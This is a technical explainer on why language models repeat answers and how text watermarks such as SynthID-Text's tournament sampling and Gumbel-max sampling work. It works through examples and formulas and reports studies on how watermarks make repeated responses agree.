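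Ruling out a model's favourite answer may not help much. Suppose a model answers "ketchup" 90% of the time, "mustard" 9% and something else 1%. If it has to avoid ketchup and the other answers keep their relative proportions, mustard rises to 90%. A real model may not keep those proportions when the request changes, but it often has a new favourite. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found that GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of its answers when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. When told "Do not pick 42", it picked 37 in 52% of them.

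Asking for something unusual has a similar effect. When Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian", the obvious example, and 34% were "rambutan". The request did increase variety. The models named twelve different fruits, compared with four when asked for any fruit, and two answers drawn at random would match about 31% of the time, compared with roughly 70% for ordinary fruits in the full census.

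Rewording the request can also reduce variety. Browne asked GPT-4o to "Say a completely random word" 100 times at each of six temperatures. "Quokka", a small Australian marsupial, came up in 155 of the 600 replies. When Browne asked for a random word that would be impossible to predict, "quokka" came up 355 times.

In each case, the new wording produces a different distribution with its own peak. Even an explicit request for certain proportions can change which answer is most common without producing those proportions. When GPT-4o was asked to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls, and swapping the percentages made it favour B.

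The order of the options also affects the answer. Gu and colleagues asked models to choose at random from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the models chose "up" most often. When "up" and "down" were moved to the front, the models favoured "left" and "right". In another test, Gemini models were told to guard one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who knew the models' habits could pick the least guarded server and succeed at least 96.6% of the time, compared with 75% against a truly random guard.

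The models could evidently have answered "durian" or "37" all along. Parikh calls such answers dormant, because the models can produce them but rarely do unless the request changes. Adding an adjective to the request isn't enough to get many of them at once.

### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which follows from their theory that raters favour typical text. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The user can also ask for answers that each have a probability below 0.10, and lowering this limit makes the results more varied.

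They compared the method with a request for a single answer and with a plain request for a list. In one test, they asked each model 40 questions that each had at least 20 correct answers, such as "Name a US state", and collected 100 answers per question. For the jokes, stories and poems, people rated how different the two texts in a pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Test | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
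|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers covered | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Distance from a fair die | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| Rated variety of jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Rated variety of stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Rated variety of poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |

For the questions, the die and the jokes, most of the improvement comes from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well matters more for stories and poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little advantage in asking for probabilities over just requesting all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87% with probabilities, while a small Llama model covered 92% and 94%.

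Verbalized Sampling can produce more varied stories. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", three examples all opened with a woman named Elara vanishing from her bed. The stories from Verbalized Sampling included a friend's farewell email, the death of the last star and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

Verbalized Sampling changes only the request, so part of the lost variety must still be present in the model. Zhang and colleagues measured how much by scoring the variety of poems written by the 70B version of Tülu 3. The base model scored 45.4%. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% with direct requests and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling, or two thirds of the base model's score.

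However, a list of 20 states covers many states even if the model writes the same list every time, because the items should all be different. Gu and colleagues found that the first values in a long list of random numbers were still biased, and that some lists repeated the same pattern every ten numbers. If a thousand users each request five words and take the first, their choices may be nearly as alike as if each had requested one word. Each user has to pick from the list at random to benefit fully from its variety.

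*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared describing a distribution with drawing from it. On five small tasks, the researchers tried eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, and the model's answers differed from the target distribution by 0.43 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Asking the model to describe the distribution cut the error to 0.03, but the prompts stated the target, so the low error mostly shows that the model could read the target from the prompt.

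A second test, on public opinion, is more informative because the prompt did not contain the result. In the usual method, a model answers a survey question as 100 imaginary people, one at a time. The distribution of those answers differed from the real distribution of opinion by 0.46. Asking the model once for the percentage of people giving each answer reduced the difference to 0.22, so the model had much more information about the range of opinions than its individual answers showed.

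### Adding random material

A prompt can also include text that varies each time it is sent. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, put a random word or sentence before requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They sent each of 100 requests to four models 100 times and counted the different items across all the lists. The table gives the median count for each model when the request did not ask for popular or well-known examples.

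| Model | Plain request | With a random word | With a random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 35 | 31 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 | 17 |

Each figure comes from 1,000 list entries, so the plain lists were almost the same every time. The random word nearly doubled the variety for the small Gemma model but hardly changed it for Claude. Meaningless strings worked as well as words for Gemma, which suggests that the words did not help by reminding the model of related things. Different prompts seem to slightly change which entries are most likely, though for Claude the most likely entries stayed mostly the same.

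In Misaki and Akiba's method, the model writes a random string and then calculates its choice from it. A common procedure is to add up the numerical codes of the characters, divide by the number of options, and use the remainder to pick one. For example, if there are three options and the string is "qX7", the codes are 113, 88 and 55, which add up to 256. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the model takes the option assigned to 1.

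The characters do not need to be perfectly random, because their biases partly cancel out in the sum. Let M be the number of options and dᵢ the bias of character i, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to make its remainders equally likely. For independent characters and a prime number of options, Misaki and Akiba prove that the bias of the final choice is at most

(√(M − 1) / 2) × (2d₁)(2d₂)…(2dₙ)

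With three options and a bias of 0.25 for each character, each additional character halves the limit, which is about 0.0007 after ten characters. If the biases are 0.5 or more, the limit does not shrink, so a longer string would not help a model that always wrote the same one.

The method often came close to a real random-number generator. It reduced the error on weighted choices by 70% to 99% across five models, although one did slightly worse on a fair coin. With the 100 open-ended requests, DeepSeek-R1 gave 6.2 distinct answers out of eight, compared with 4.7 when told to be diverse and 5.6 at the higher temperature. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often failed to carry out the calculation.

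Gu and colleagues had less success when they asked models to invent their own random seed, because the models favoured certain seeds. The length of the string may explain the difference, because a short seed can be a single choice that the model makes repeatedly, such as 42, while a long string combines many small choices.

### Using a real random number

The bias almost disappears if the randomness comes from outside the model. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 into the prompt and asked for one of seven colours: red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink or black. Given 0.639, the model multiplied it by 7, dropped the decimals to get 4, and counted from zero to reach purple. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a statistical test for equal probabilities, but smaller ones failed.

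Letting the model run code does not reliably produce random answers. The Gemini models wrote a correct line of Python to generate a random number, but the program started from the same state in every new session and kept returning the same few results. This is the fixed-seed effect from the first section, and it would also make two different models agree if they ran the same code from the same seed. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed solved the problem for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction.

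These experiments show that a model can turn a random number into a fair choice from a given list, but not how many answers it could produce by itself. For "Pick a word", the model would first have to write a list of candidates, which could include the usual favourites. Choosing at random from that list would reduce repetition but wouldn't add any word the model had left out.

### Changing the model

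Developers can also train for variety directly, as GX-Chen and colleagues did by giving rare good answers higher rewards. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve quality and diversity together, with special tokens that select one of several modes of answering. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning can also help if its examples are varied enough. Training could teach the model new answers, so the success of these methods is weaker evidence that the old ones were still there.

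A more direct test is to undo part of the training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a finished model's layers, the successive stages through which it processes text, to their state before post-training. In three model families, this made answers to open-ended questions more varied, and most were still correct. Adding Verbalized Sampling increased variety further. Restoring the same number of layers at the very beginning or end of the model worked less well, so the loss of variety seems to depend more on some layers than others.

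*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* applies different amounts of the change that tuning makes to a base model. With none of the change applied, Qwen2.5's answers missed the target distributions by 0.20 on average, and the most common answer had a probability of 0.59. With all of it applied, the average miss was 0.46 and the probability was 0.95. At 125% of the change, the average miss rose to 0.52. The narrowing therefore grows with the size of the change and disappears when the change is removed.

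Going back to the base model would not make the choice even, however. The base models in these tests also missed the more complicated targets, and those Parikh tested already leaned towards the census favourites. Restoring the base model's variety would bring back many rare answers, but "oak" could still be the most likely tree.

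## What is tournament sampling, and which models use it?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choices that someone with a secret key can detect. Changing the temperature or the wording of a request changes the distribution from which a model draws, while a watermark changes where the random numbers for each draw come from. Normally the software uses fresh random numbers, but with keyed sampling it computes them from the secret key and the few tokens just before the next one, called the keyed context. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but its owner can recompute them later and check whether a text's words fit them.

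Tournament sampling is the keyed sampling method used in SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and a test of it on Google's Gemini chatbot.

### One tournament, step by step

Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", and the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.5, "overcast" 0.3 and "windy" 0.2. A tournament with m rounds chooses the next token as follows:

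1. The software puts the last four tokens and the secret key through a hash function, which turns them into a single number, the seed. The same tokens and key always give the same seed, while changing any of them gives an unrelated one.
2. From the seed, it computes a pseudorandom bit, 0 or 1, for every token in the vocabulary, with new bits for each round.
3. It draws 2^m candidates from the model's distribution in the ordinary way, so a likely token usually appears several times.
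4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher bit wins, and a random choice settles ties.
5. It pairs the winners again, compares their bits for the next round, and continues until one candidate is left. That candidate becomes the next token.

A three-round tournament has eight candidates. The table shows one possible tournament, in which the software drew "grey" four times and each of the other words twice.

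| Round | Bits for grey, overcast, windy | Pairs | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | grey–overcast, grey–windy, overcast–grey, windy–grey | grey, windy, grey, grey |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1 | grey–windy, grey–grey | windy, grey |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | windy–grey | grey |

In the first round, "grey" and "windy" tie in two pairs, and each word wins one of them by chance. The key and the context determine the bits, but not which candidates are drawn or how ties are broken, so "windy" could win if the software ran this tournament again with the same key and context.

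The first token of a reply has no earlier reply tokens for context, so the published algorithm uses the last four tokens of the prompt.

Most of the experiments by Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds. Actually running a 30-round tournament would require 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion, for every token, but the software can instead calculate each token's chance of winning and make a single draw. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's small open models, a 30-round tournament increased the time per token by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

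### What one round does to the probabilities

Let p(x) be the probability of token x, g(x) its bit in this round, and G the total probability of all tokens with bit 1. The two candidates in a pair are independent draws from p.

A token x with bit 1 is the first candidate with probability p(x). Its opponent has bit 0 with probability 1 − G, in which case x wins, and bit 1 with probability G, in which case x wins half the time. The chance that x is the first candidate and wins is therefore p(x)(1 − G + G/2), or p(x)(1 − G/2). The chance that x is the second candidate and wins is the same, so x wins with total probability p(x)(2 − G).

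A token with bit 0 can win only by a tie-break against another token with bit 0. That happens with probability p(x)(1 − G)/2 for each place in the pair, or p(x)(1 − G) in total. One formula covers both cases:

p′(x) = p(x)(1 + g(x) − G)

In the first round of the example, "grey" and "windy" have bit 1, so G is 0.7. Multiplying their probabilities by 1.3 raises "grey" from 0.5 to 0.65 and "windy" from 0.2 to 0.26. Multiplying the probability of "overcast" by 0.3 lowers it from 0.3 to 0.09.

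Another key or context would give other bits. Three words can have eight patterns of bits, all equally likely:

| Bits for grey, overcast, windy | grey | overcast | windy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
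| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

For any distribution, the probabilities averaged over all keys are exactly the model's original ones. The average of g(x) is 1/2. The average of G is also 1/2, because each token contributes its probability half the time. These averages cancel in the formula and leave p(x).

Later rounds work the same way. The winners of separate pairs are independent draws from p′, so the second round applies the formula to p′ with new bits. If the new bits are 0, 1 and 1, the probabilities 0.65, 0.09 and 0.26 become about 0.42, 0.15 and 0.43. No round changes the probabilities averaged over keys, so 30 rounds leave those averages unchanged too.

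The effect of a single round on a token's probability depends on how much probability the other tokens have. If a word has a probability of 0.99, one round can lower it no further than 0.9801, which happens when the word has bit 0 and every other token has bit 1. If those bits are reversed, the probability rises to 0.9999. Over the whole tournament, the word still wins for 99 keys out of 100. In a flat distribution over 1,000 words, G is close to 1/2, so one round makes about half the words three times as likely as the other half.

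### Reading the mark

To check a text, the detector computes the seed at each position, looks up the bits of the token that appears there, and averages the bits over all positions and rounds. It needs the key but not the model. The average should be close to 0.5 in text written without the key and higher in watermarked text, because tokens with bit 1 win more often.

The formula gives the size of the difference. After one round, the winner has bit 1 with probability G(2 − G). Averaged over keys, this comes to

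1/2 + (1 − Σ p(x)²)/4

The sum Σ p(x)² is the model's repetition rate. It is 0.38 in the weather example, so the winner has bit 1 about 65.5% of the time. That falls below 55% for a model that puts 0.9 on one word and spreads the rest thinly, and to exactly 50% for a model that always gives the same word, which leaves nothing to detect. A collapsed distribution therefore carries little of the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues list mode collapse from RLHF among the things that can reduce a model's entropy and so weaken the watermark.

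The same formula explains why extra rounds have less and less effect. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates a theorem from the supplement to the SynthID-Text paper: on average over keys, a round raises the repetition rate unless one token already has all the probability. In the weather example, the repetition rate averaged over the eight patterns rises from 0.38 to 0.43. The winner of the second round then has a second-round bit of 1 about 64.2% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the first round.

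Tests on open models show that tournament sampling's watermark is harder to detect when the model has fewer plausible next tokens to choose from. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) applied the public version of SynthID-Text to Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught 39% of watermarked 200-token prose passages from each model, and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. On computer code, which often leaves the model little choice, it did barely better than chance. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark when both runs started from the same random seed.

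### What "non-distortionary" means

Dathathri and colleagues call a watermark single-token non-distortionary if each token, averaged over seeds, has the same probability as in the original model. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines an "unbiased" watermark the same way. The bottom row of the table above is an example.

The property doesn't apply to any one seed. For a given key and context, the tournament favours some words, as the other rows show. This is why *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) could detect SynthID-Text on an open model with a test designed for green-list watermarks, in which the key marks part of the vocabulary as "green" and the software raises the scores of those tokens. Unlike a two-candidate tournament, the green-list method also shifts the average over keys.

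A token's probability of winning a match depends on the number of candidates, N. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) gives this probability as p(x)(1 − G)^(N−1) for a token with bit 0 and p(x)[1 − (1 − G)^N]/G for a token with bit 1. Setting N to 2 gives the earlier formula.

With three candidates per match, the average probabilities no longer match the original ones. For example, if two words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, nothing changes when their bits are equal. When only the likelier word has bit 1, its probability rises to 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. When only the other word has bit 1, the likelier word's probability falls to 0.9³ = 0.729. Its average over the four bit patterns is 0.882 instead of 0.9. Dathathri and colleagues offer this as a "distortionary" setting, which makes the watermark easier to detect but somewhat reduces quality.

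Even with two candidates, single-token non-distortion doesn't guarantee that a whole response keeps its original distribution. Suppose two words each have a probability of 0.5, and the same four-token context comes up twice in one response. Ordinary sampling would pick the same word both times in half of all cases. Keyed sampling uses the same bits for both draws. For half of all keys, the two words have different bits, and one round changes their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The draws then match in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases, so the overall rate is about 56%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a probability of 0.5 in each draw, but the two draws are now correlated. Further rounds strengthen this effect, which can lead to loops of repeated phrases in a long text.

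Repeated-context masking prevents this. The software keeps a list of the contexts it has already used. If the last four tokens are on the list, it draws the next token with ordinary random numbers and leaves it unmarked. Averaged over keys, every complete response then has the same probability as it would without the watermark, a property called single-sequence non-distortion.

In the basic version, the list lasts for a single response. When someone sends the same prompt again, the first draw has the same context, and therefore the same seed and bits. The software can also keep the contexts of the last K responses, which extends the guarantee to sequences of K responses. This requires more computation and leaves more tokens unmarked, which makes detection harder.

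Dathathri and colleagues used the basic version in their experiments and acknowledge that it causes "some reduction to inter-response diversity". Answers to the same prompt become more alike, although each answer's probability, averaged over keys, stays the same. How much this matters for one-word answers and whether it can affect two different models are separate questions.

Their main quality test could not have revealed this loss. They sent a random share of Gemini's traffic to a watermarked model and compared about 20 million responses with and without the mark. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, both well within what chance would produce. But each user rated only one response and had no way of knowing whether other users had received nearly the same one.

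### Gumbel-max sampling

The main alternative to the tournament, Gumbel-max sampling, is deterministic once the key and context are known. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) attributes it to Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner. Like SynthID-Text, it computes its random numbers from a secret key and the preceding tokens, but it gives each token x a single pseudorandom number u(x) between 0 and 1 instead of bits. The software then picks the token with the smallest value of −ln u(x)/p(x), the rule that Daliri, Musco and Suresh analysed. The name comes from an equivalent form, which adds Gumbel noise, −ln(−ln u(x)), to ln p(x) and picks the token with the largest sum.

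The rule also preserves the model's probabilities on average. If u is uniformly random, −ln u follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, and dividing it by p(x) changes the rate to p(x). When several independent exponential values are compared, each one's chance of being the smallest is proportional to its rate, so the rule picks each token with probability p(x).

Suppose the key and context give "grey" the number 0.4, "overcast" 0.8 and "windy" 0.5. The values are then 0.92/0.5 = 1.83, 0.22/0.3 = 0.74 and 0.69/0.2 = 3.47, so "overcast" wins with the lowest. It will win whenever the same key, context and probabilities recur, even though the model gives "grey" the highest probability. A one-round tournament with the bits 1, 0 and 1 would still give each word some chance. With more rounds, a tournament also tends towards a single winner, but some ordinary randomness remains in how candidates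 are drawn and ties are broken.

Dathathri and colleagues compared the two methods using the same four-token context and the same masking. Both made responses to the same prompt less varied. At a given level of detectability, tournament sampling preserved more of the variety.

Several newer systems keep the Gumbel-max rule but try to restore the variety. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second key. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes software that holds several sets of keys and secretly picks one for each request. Two requests with the same prompt then share their random numbers only if they get the same set, which would happen one time in 64 with 64 equally likely sets. The software can also mix the keyed noise with private noise, which makes answers more varied but the watermark slightly harder to detect.

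### Why companies began marking text in 2026

Google introduced its watermark voluntarily, but most of the others followed a change in the law. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies whose systems generate content to mark it in a machine-readable form. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 and, according to the United Nations University, covers synthetic audio, images and video as well as text.

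The law doesn't prescribe tournament sampling or any other method. Nemecek and colleagues report that by August about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed a voluntary code of practice that accepts watermarking as one way to comply. Signatories must also provide a means of detection. Each company that watermarks uses its own scheme and keys.

### Models that use tournament sampling

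Google put SynthID-Text into the Gemini and Gemini Advanced chatbots in 2024, but the watermark did not cover every way of using the models. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* tested Gemini 1.5 Flash through the API, the interface for developers' programs, and found no sign of the watermark, which agreed with Google's account at the time.

Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes it as "a version of" the SynthID-Text approach, in which the key and a few preceding words determine choices such as whether to use "overcast" or "grey". The company says it added the watermark because of the EU law, but it applies the mark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region.

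Claude models launched since 2 August have carried the mark from the start, and Anthropic has been adding it to older models, for which the law allows a transition period. The list in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now runs from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. It covers Anthropic's own products and API, and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In six of the older models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from its default.

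Anthropic has not published the settings, and the phrase "a version of" doesn't specify how many rounds the tournament has, how many preceding tokens make up the context, or how long the software remembers used contexts. Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders also can't tell whether Claude uses the non-distortionary setting or switches the watermark off when the next token is nearly certain. Anthropic writes that the watermark "isn't applied" where only one output is correct, as after "2 + 2 =". This could describe such a switch, or it could loosely describe the formula, which hardly changes a token's probability when it is already close to 1.

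Anyone who runs an open model can use tournament sampling too. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* announced the method's inclusion in Transformers, a widely used software library for language models. The watermark is part of the sampling software, not the model's weights, so whether an open model's output carries it can depend on who is running the model.

### Models with other watermarks

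The French developer Mistral presented Keyrings, which uses Gumbel-max sampling, on 2 December 2026. Mistral has proved Keyrings' mathematical guarantees in the proof checker Lean. vLLM, open-source software for running language models on servers, also offers Gumbel-max sampling as an option (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026, *Watermarking in vLLM*).

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would phase in text watermarking in response to the EU law. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, in which OpenAI set out these plans, describes watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The system is called textGrain (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). It covers ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in the EU, and API customers anywhere can choose to switch it on. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops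 to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported on 6 October that the API option was available immediately and that marking in ChatGPT and Codex would begin within weeks.

OpenAI also uses the SynthID name, though its customer help page *EU AI Act* lists SynthID watermarks for images and audio but not for text. Mistral's comparison of text watermarks treats textGrain and SynthID-Text as separate methods.

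Text that developers request from xAI's Grok models through the API carries an invisible watermark by default, but a team's administrators can opt out, according to *Output Watermarking* in SpaceXSI's documentation for the models. Two developers who send the same prompt to the same Grok model may therefore differ in whether the text they receive is watermarked.

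## Can a watermark make answers match?

A watermark can make a single model repeat its answers. Keyed sampling computes pseudorandom numbers from a key and the few preceding tokens, so when two responses share those tokens, their next tokens are drawn with the same numbers. Long replies often diverge early, after which their preceding tokens differ. A one-word answer has no earlier words that could differ, so everyone who sends the same prompt under the same key gets a first token drawn with the same numbers.

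Systems differ in the context they use for a reply's first token. The algorithm by Dathathri and colleagues takes tokens from the prompt, but vLLM uses only tokens from the reply and fills the empty places with padding (Guo, Lin and colleagues, *SOLO*, 2026). The first token of every vLLM reply therefore has the same context, whatever the prompt. With either method, sending the same prompt again gives the same pseudorandom numbers for the first token. Anthropic has not published which context Claude uses.

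The coupled draws in the first section used fresh random numbers each time, so each word stayed as common as before in the long run. A company that keeps one watermark key instead reuses the same numbers whenever the same prompt comes in. If a model splits its probability evenly between "lantern" and "ember", one key may lead to "lantern" nearly every time and another to "ember". Each word still comes up half the time on average across all possible keys, but users see the results of only one key.

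### Two equally likely words

The formula for one round of a tournament is enough to calculate how strong this effect is for two words. The calculation below is original, not taken from Dathathri and colleagues.

Let p be the first word's probability at some point in the tournament, and let x = p(1 − p). Two responses drawn with the same key and context match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 − 2x. The match rate is 50% for an even split (x = 0.25) and 100% when one word is certain (x = 0).

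The next round has three possible outcomes:

- Both words get the same bit, which happens half the time. Neither p nor x changes.
- Only the first word gets a 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Its probability becomes p(2 − p), and the new x is p(2 − p)(1 − p)².
- Only the second word gets a 1, also a quarter of the time. The first word's probability becomes p², and the new x is p²(1 − p²).

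The last two values of x add up to 2x(1 − x). The average after the round is therefore

x/2 + ¼ × 2x(1 − x) = x − x²/2

Averaged over keys, each round lowers the mean of x by half the mean of x². Starting from an even split, the first round lowers x from 0.25 to an average of 0.21875. This gives a match rate of 56.25%, which the previous section rounded.

After the first round, x depends on the key, so calculating the next step requires the mean of x² over all keys. That mean is never smaller than the square of the mean of x, so using the square gives the smallest possible fall in the mean of x. Thirty steps calculated this way bring the mean of x down to about 0.050, so the match rate is at least 89.9%. Taking the spread of x into account raises the figure to about 97%.

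| Split between the two words | Independent draws | Same key and context, one round | Same key and context, 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 56.3% | at least 89.9% |
| 90/10 | 82% | 82.8% | at least 92.5% |
| 99/1 | 98.0% | 98.0% | at least 98.3% |

The watermark has a large effect when a model gives two words similar probabilities, and almost none when one word already has nearly all the probability. Most models in the census give only about two different answers in eight runs, so a watermark could not have added much to their repetition.

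### Ten identical answers

Many applications draw several responses to one prompt and use the most common answer, or take disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Both uses assume that the responses are independent. Guo and colleagues tested both uses under vLLM's default watermark, which applies Gumbel-max sampling with one key and a context of four reply tokens. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 600 trivia questions from TriviaQA and drew ten short answers to each at a temperature of 1.

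All ten answers were identical for 99.9% of the questions, compared with 36% without the watermark. With another model, Ministral-3-8B, the share rose from 5% to 99.6%.

This happens because Gumbel-max sampling is deterministic. All ten responses start from the same padding, so they begin with the same token. They then have the same context for the second token, so that matches too, and so on until a context repeats within a response. At that point the software switches to ordinary random numbers, but short answers rarely last long enough for this to happen. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with longer solutions, only 8% of requests produced ten identical responses.

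The accuracy of the most common answer fell only slightly, from 57.1% to 54.7%, but the size of the majority no longer indicated whether that answer was correct. Without the watermark, questions the model answered correctly tended to have a larger majority than questions it got wrong. Given one random question of each kind, choosing the one with the larger majority would identify the correctly answered question 83% of the time. With the watermark, this fell to 50%, the same as chance, because nearly every vote was unanimous.

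Guo and colleagues also tested SynthID-Text, which uses tournament sampling. When five models reasoned step by step before answering trivia questions, all ten responses were identical for an average of 27% of questions, compared with 67% for Gumbel-max with one key and about 0.5% for responses that were independent by design. Across the trivia tests, tournament sampling closed 44% of the gap between the normal agreement rate and complete agreement, while Gumbel-max closed 85%.

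Tournament sampling therefore also couples answers, but less than we might expect from the calculation for two equally likely words. One likely reason is that many trivia questions have a strong favourite, so x starts small and falls slowly. The probabilities of the possible answers may also differ between responses with different reasoning.

Newer methods lose less variety, according to their developers. Sander and colleagues compared their TextSeal with tournaments of 2 to 20 rounds, varying the number of rounds to trade variety for detectability. They measured variety by how much wording two responses to the same prompt shared. In their tests, TextSeal kept more variety than tournament sampling at the same detection strength. Mistral reports a similar advantage for Keyrings over both. Each group's tests favour its own method, including those of Dathathri and colleagues. The ranking is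 therefore less certain than the loss of variety, which all the groups acknowledge.

### Fixed phrases before the answer

Responses that start differently can return to the same context. Many longer replies introduce their answer with a fixed phrase or label, such as "The answer is" or a JSON field name. If this fixed text is at least four tokens long, it fills the whole context. The software then uses the same pseudorandom numbers for the answer in every response, however much the earlier reasoning varied. Guo and colleagues call such phrases template funnels.

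The table shows how often all ten of Qwen's responses to a trivia question were identical in three formats.

| Sampling method | Short answer | Reasoning, then answer | Reasoning and answer in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 36% | 2% | 0% |
| vLLM default | 99.9% | 88% | 99% |
| No watermark where the context overlaps the prompt | 36% | 20% | 91% |
| Default, with random text added to each prompt | 81% | 41% | 42% |
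| Two keys, the second used 10% of the time | 69% | 24% | 12% |
| Two keys, used equally often | 59% | 14% | 4% |

Leaving the start of a reply unwatermarked fully restores the variety of short answers, but the JSON template makes the responses converge again later. Random text in the prompt helps only partly, because it can change the model's probabilities but not the watermark's contexts, which vLLM takes from the reply.

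A longer context makes accidental matches rarer, but a long enough phrase before the answer still fills it. With an eight-token context and a one-token phrase, agreement moved 9% of the way from its normal level to complete agreement. With phrases long enough to fill the context, it moved 15% to 19% of the way. Even with a one-token phrase, agreement moved 28% of the way for a four-token context and 44% for a two-token context, because the responses often stated the answer earlier, after similar wording in their reasoning.

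The same could happen in models that reason before giving a one-word answer. If the fixed tokens between the reasoning and the answer fill the context, the random numbers for the answer would not depend on the reasoning. No published test covers this case.

### A formula for the extra agreement

Guo and colleagues derive a formula for how often two responses from one model agree:

P(match) = Σ p(x)² + ρκ(1 − Σ p(x)²)

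The first term is the model's repetition rate with independent draws. The second term adds a fraction ρκ of the gap between that rate and 100%. Here ρ is the probability that both responses reach the same context just before the answer, and κ is the probability that they then use the same pseudorandom numbers. The formula assumes that the answer is a single token drawn by Gumbel-max sampling and that the token probabilities at that point are the same for both responses.

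For a one-word answer to a repeated prompt, ρ is 1. With one key, κ is also 1, so the responses always match. If TextSeal picks its second key for a token with probability λ, two responses use the same key with probability κ = λ² + (1 − λ)². At TextSeal's default of λ = 0.1, κ is 0.82, and no choice of λ can bring it below 0.5. For two equally likely answers, the default lowers the match rate from 100% to 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 91%.

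The same two quantities determine how informative a vote is. Among K responses, coupling multiplies the variance of an answer's share of the vote by 1 + (K − 1)ρκ. With ten fully coupled responses, the factor is 10, so they carry no more information than one response. With the two-key default, the factor is still 8.4.

### What the remedies cost

A company can remove the coupling by giving every response in a request its own key. The detector has no record of which key a text used, so it has to try them all, and each extra try adds a chance of a false alarm. Guo and colleagues calculate that to keep the false alarm rate at 1% with ten keys, the detector must raise its threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. The higher threshold makes it miss more marked text.

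Another exact remedy is to keep one key and extend repeated-context masking to all the responses in a request. But responses to the same prompt share many phrases, so in one test only 53% of the positions the detector scored carried the watermark.

SOLO, Guo and colleagues' proposed method, keeps this shared record but makes contexts less likely to match. Its context consists of the last two tokens and two more that a hash function selects from the 30 tokens before them. Responses that share a short phrase often differ further back, so this change raised the marked share to 68%.

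The table compares these methods. The match rates follow from the formula, assuming two equally likely answers and a shared context. The detection rates come from Qwen2.5-7B's JSON answers to mathematics problems, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Method | Match rate | Marked responses detected |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 100% | 51.6% |
| A random choice from 16 keys | 53% | 29.1% |
| A separate key for each of ten responses | 50% | 33.1% |
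| One key, with a shared record of contexts | 50% | 28.6% |
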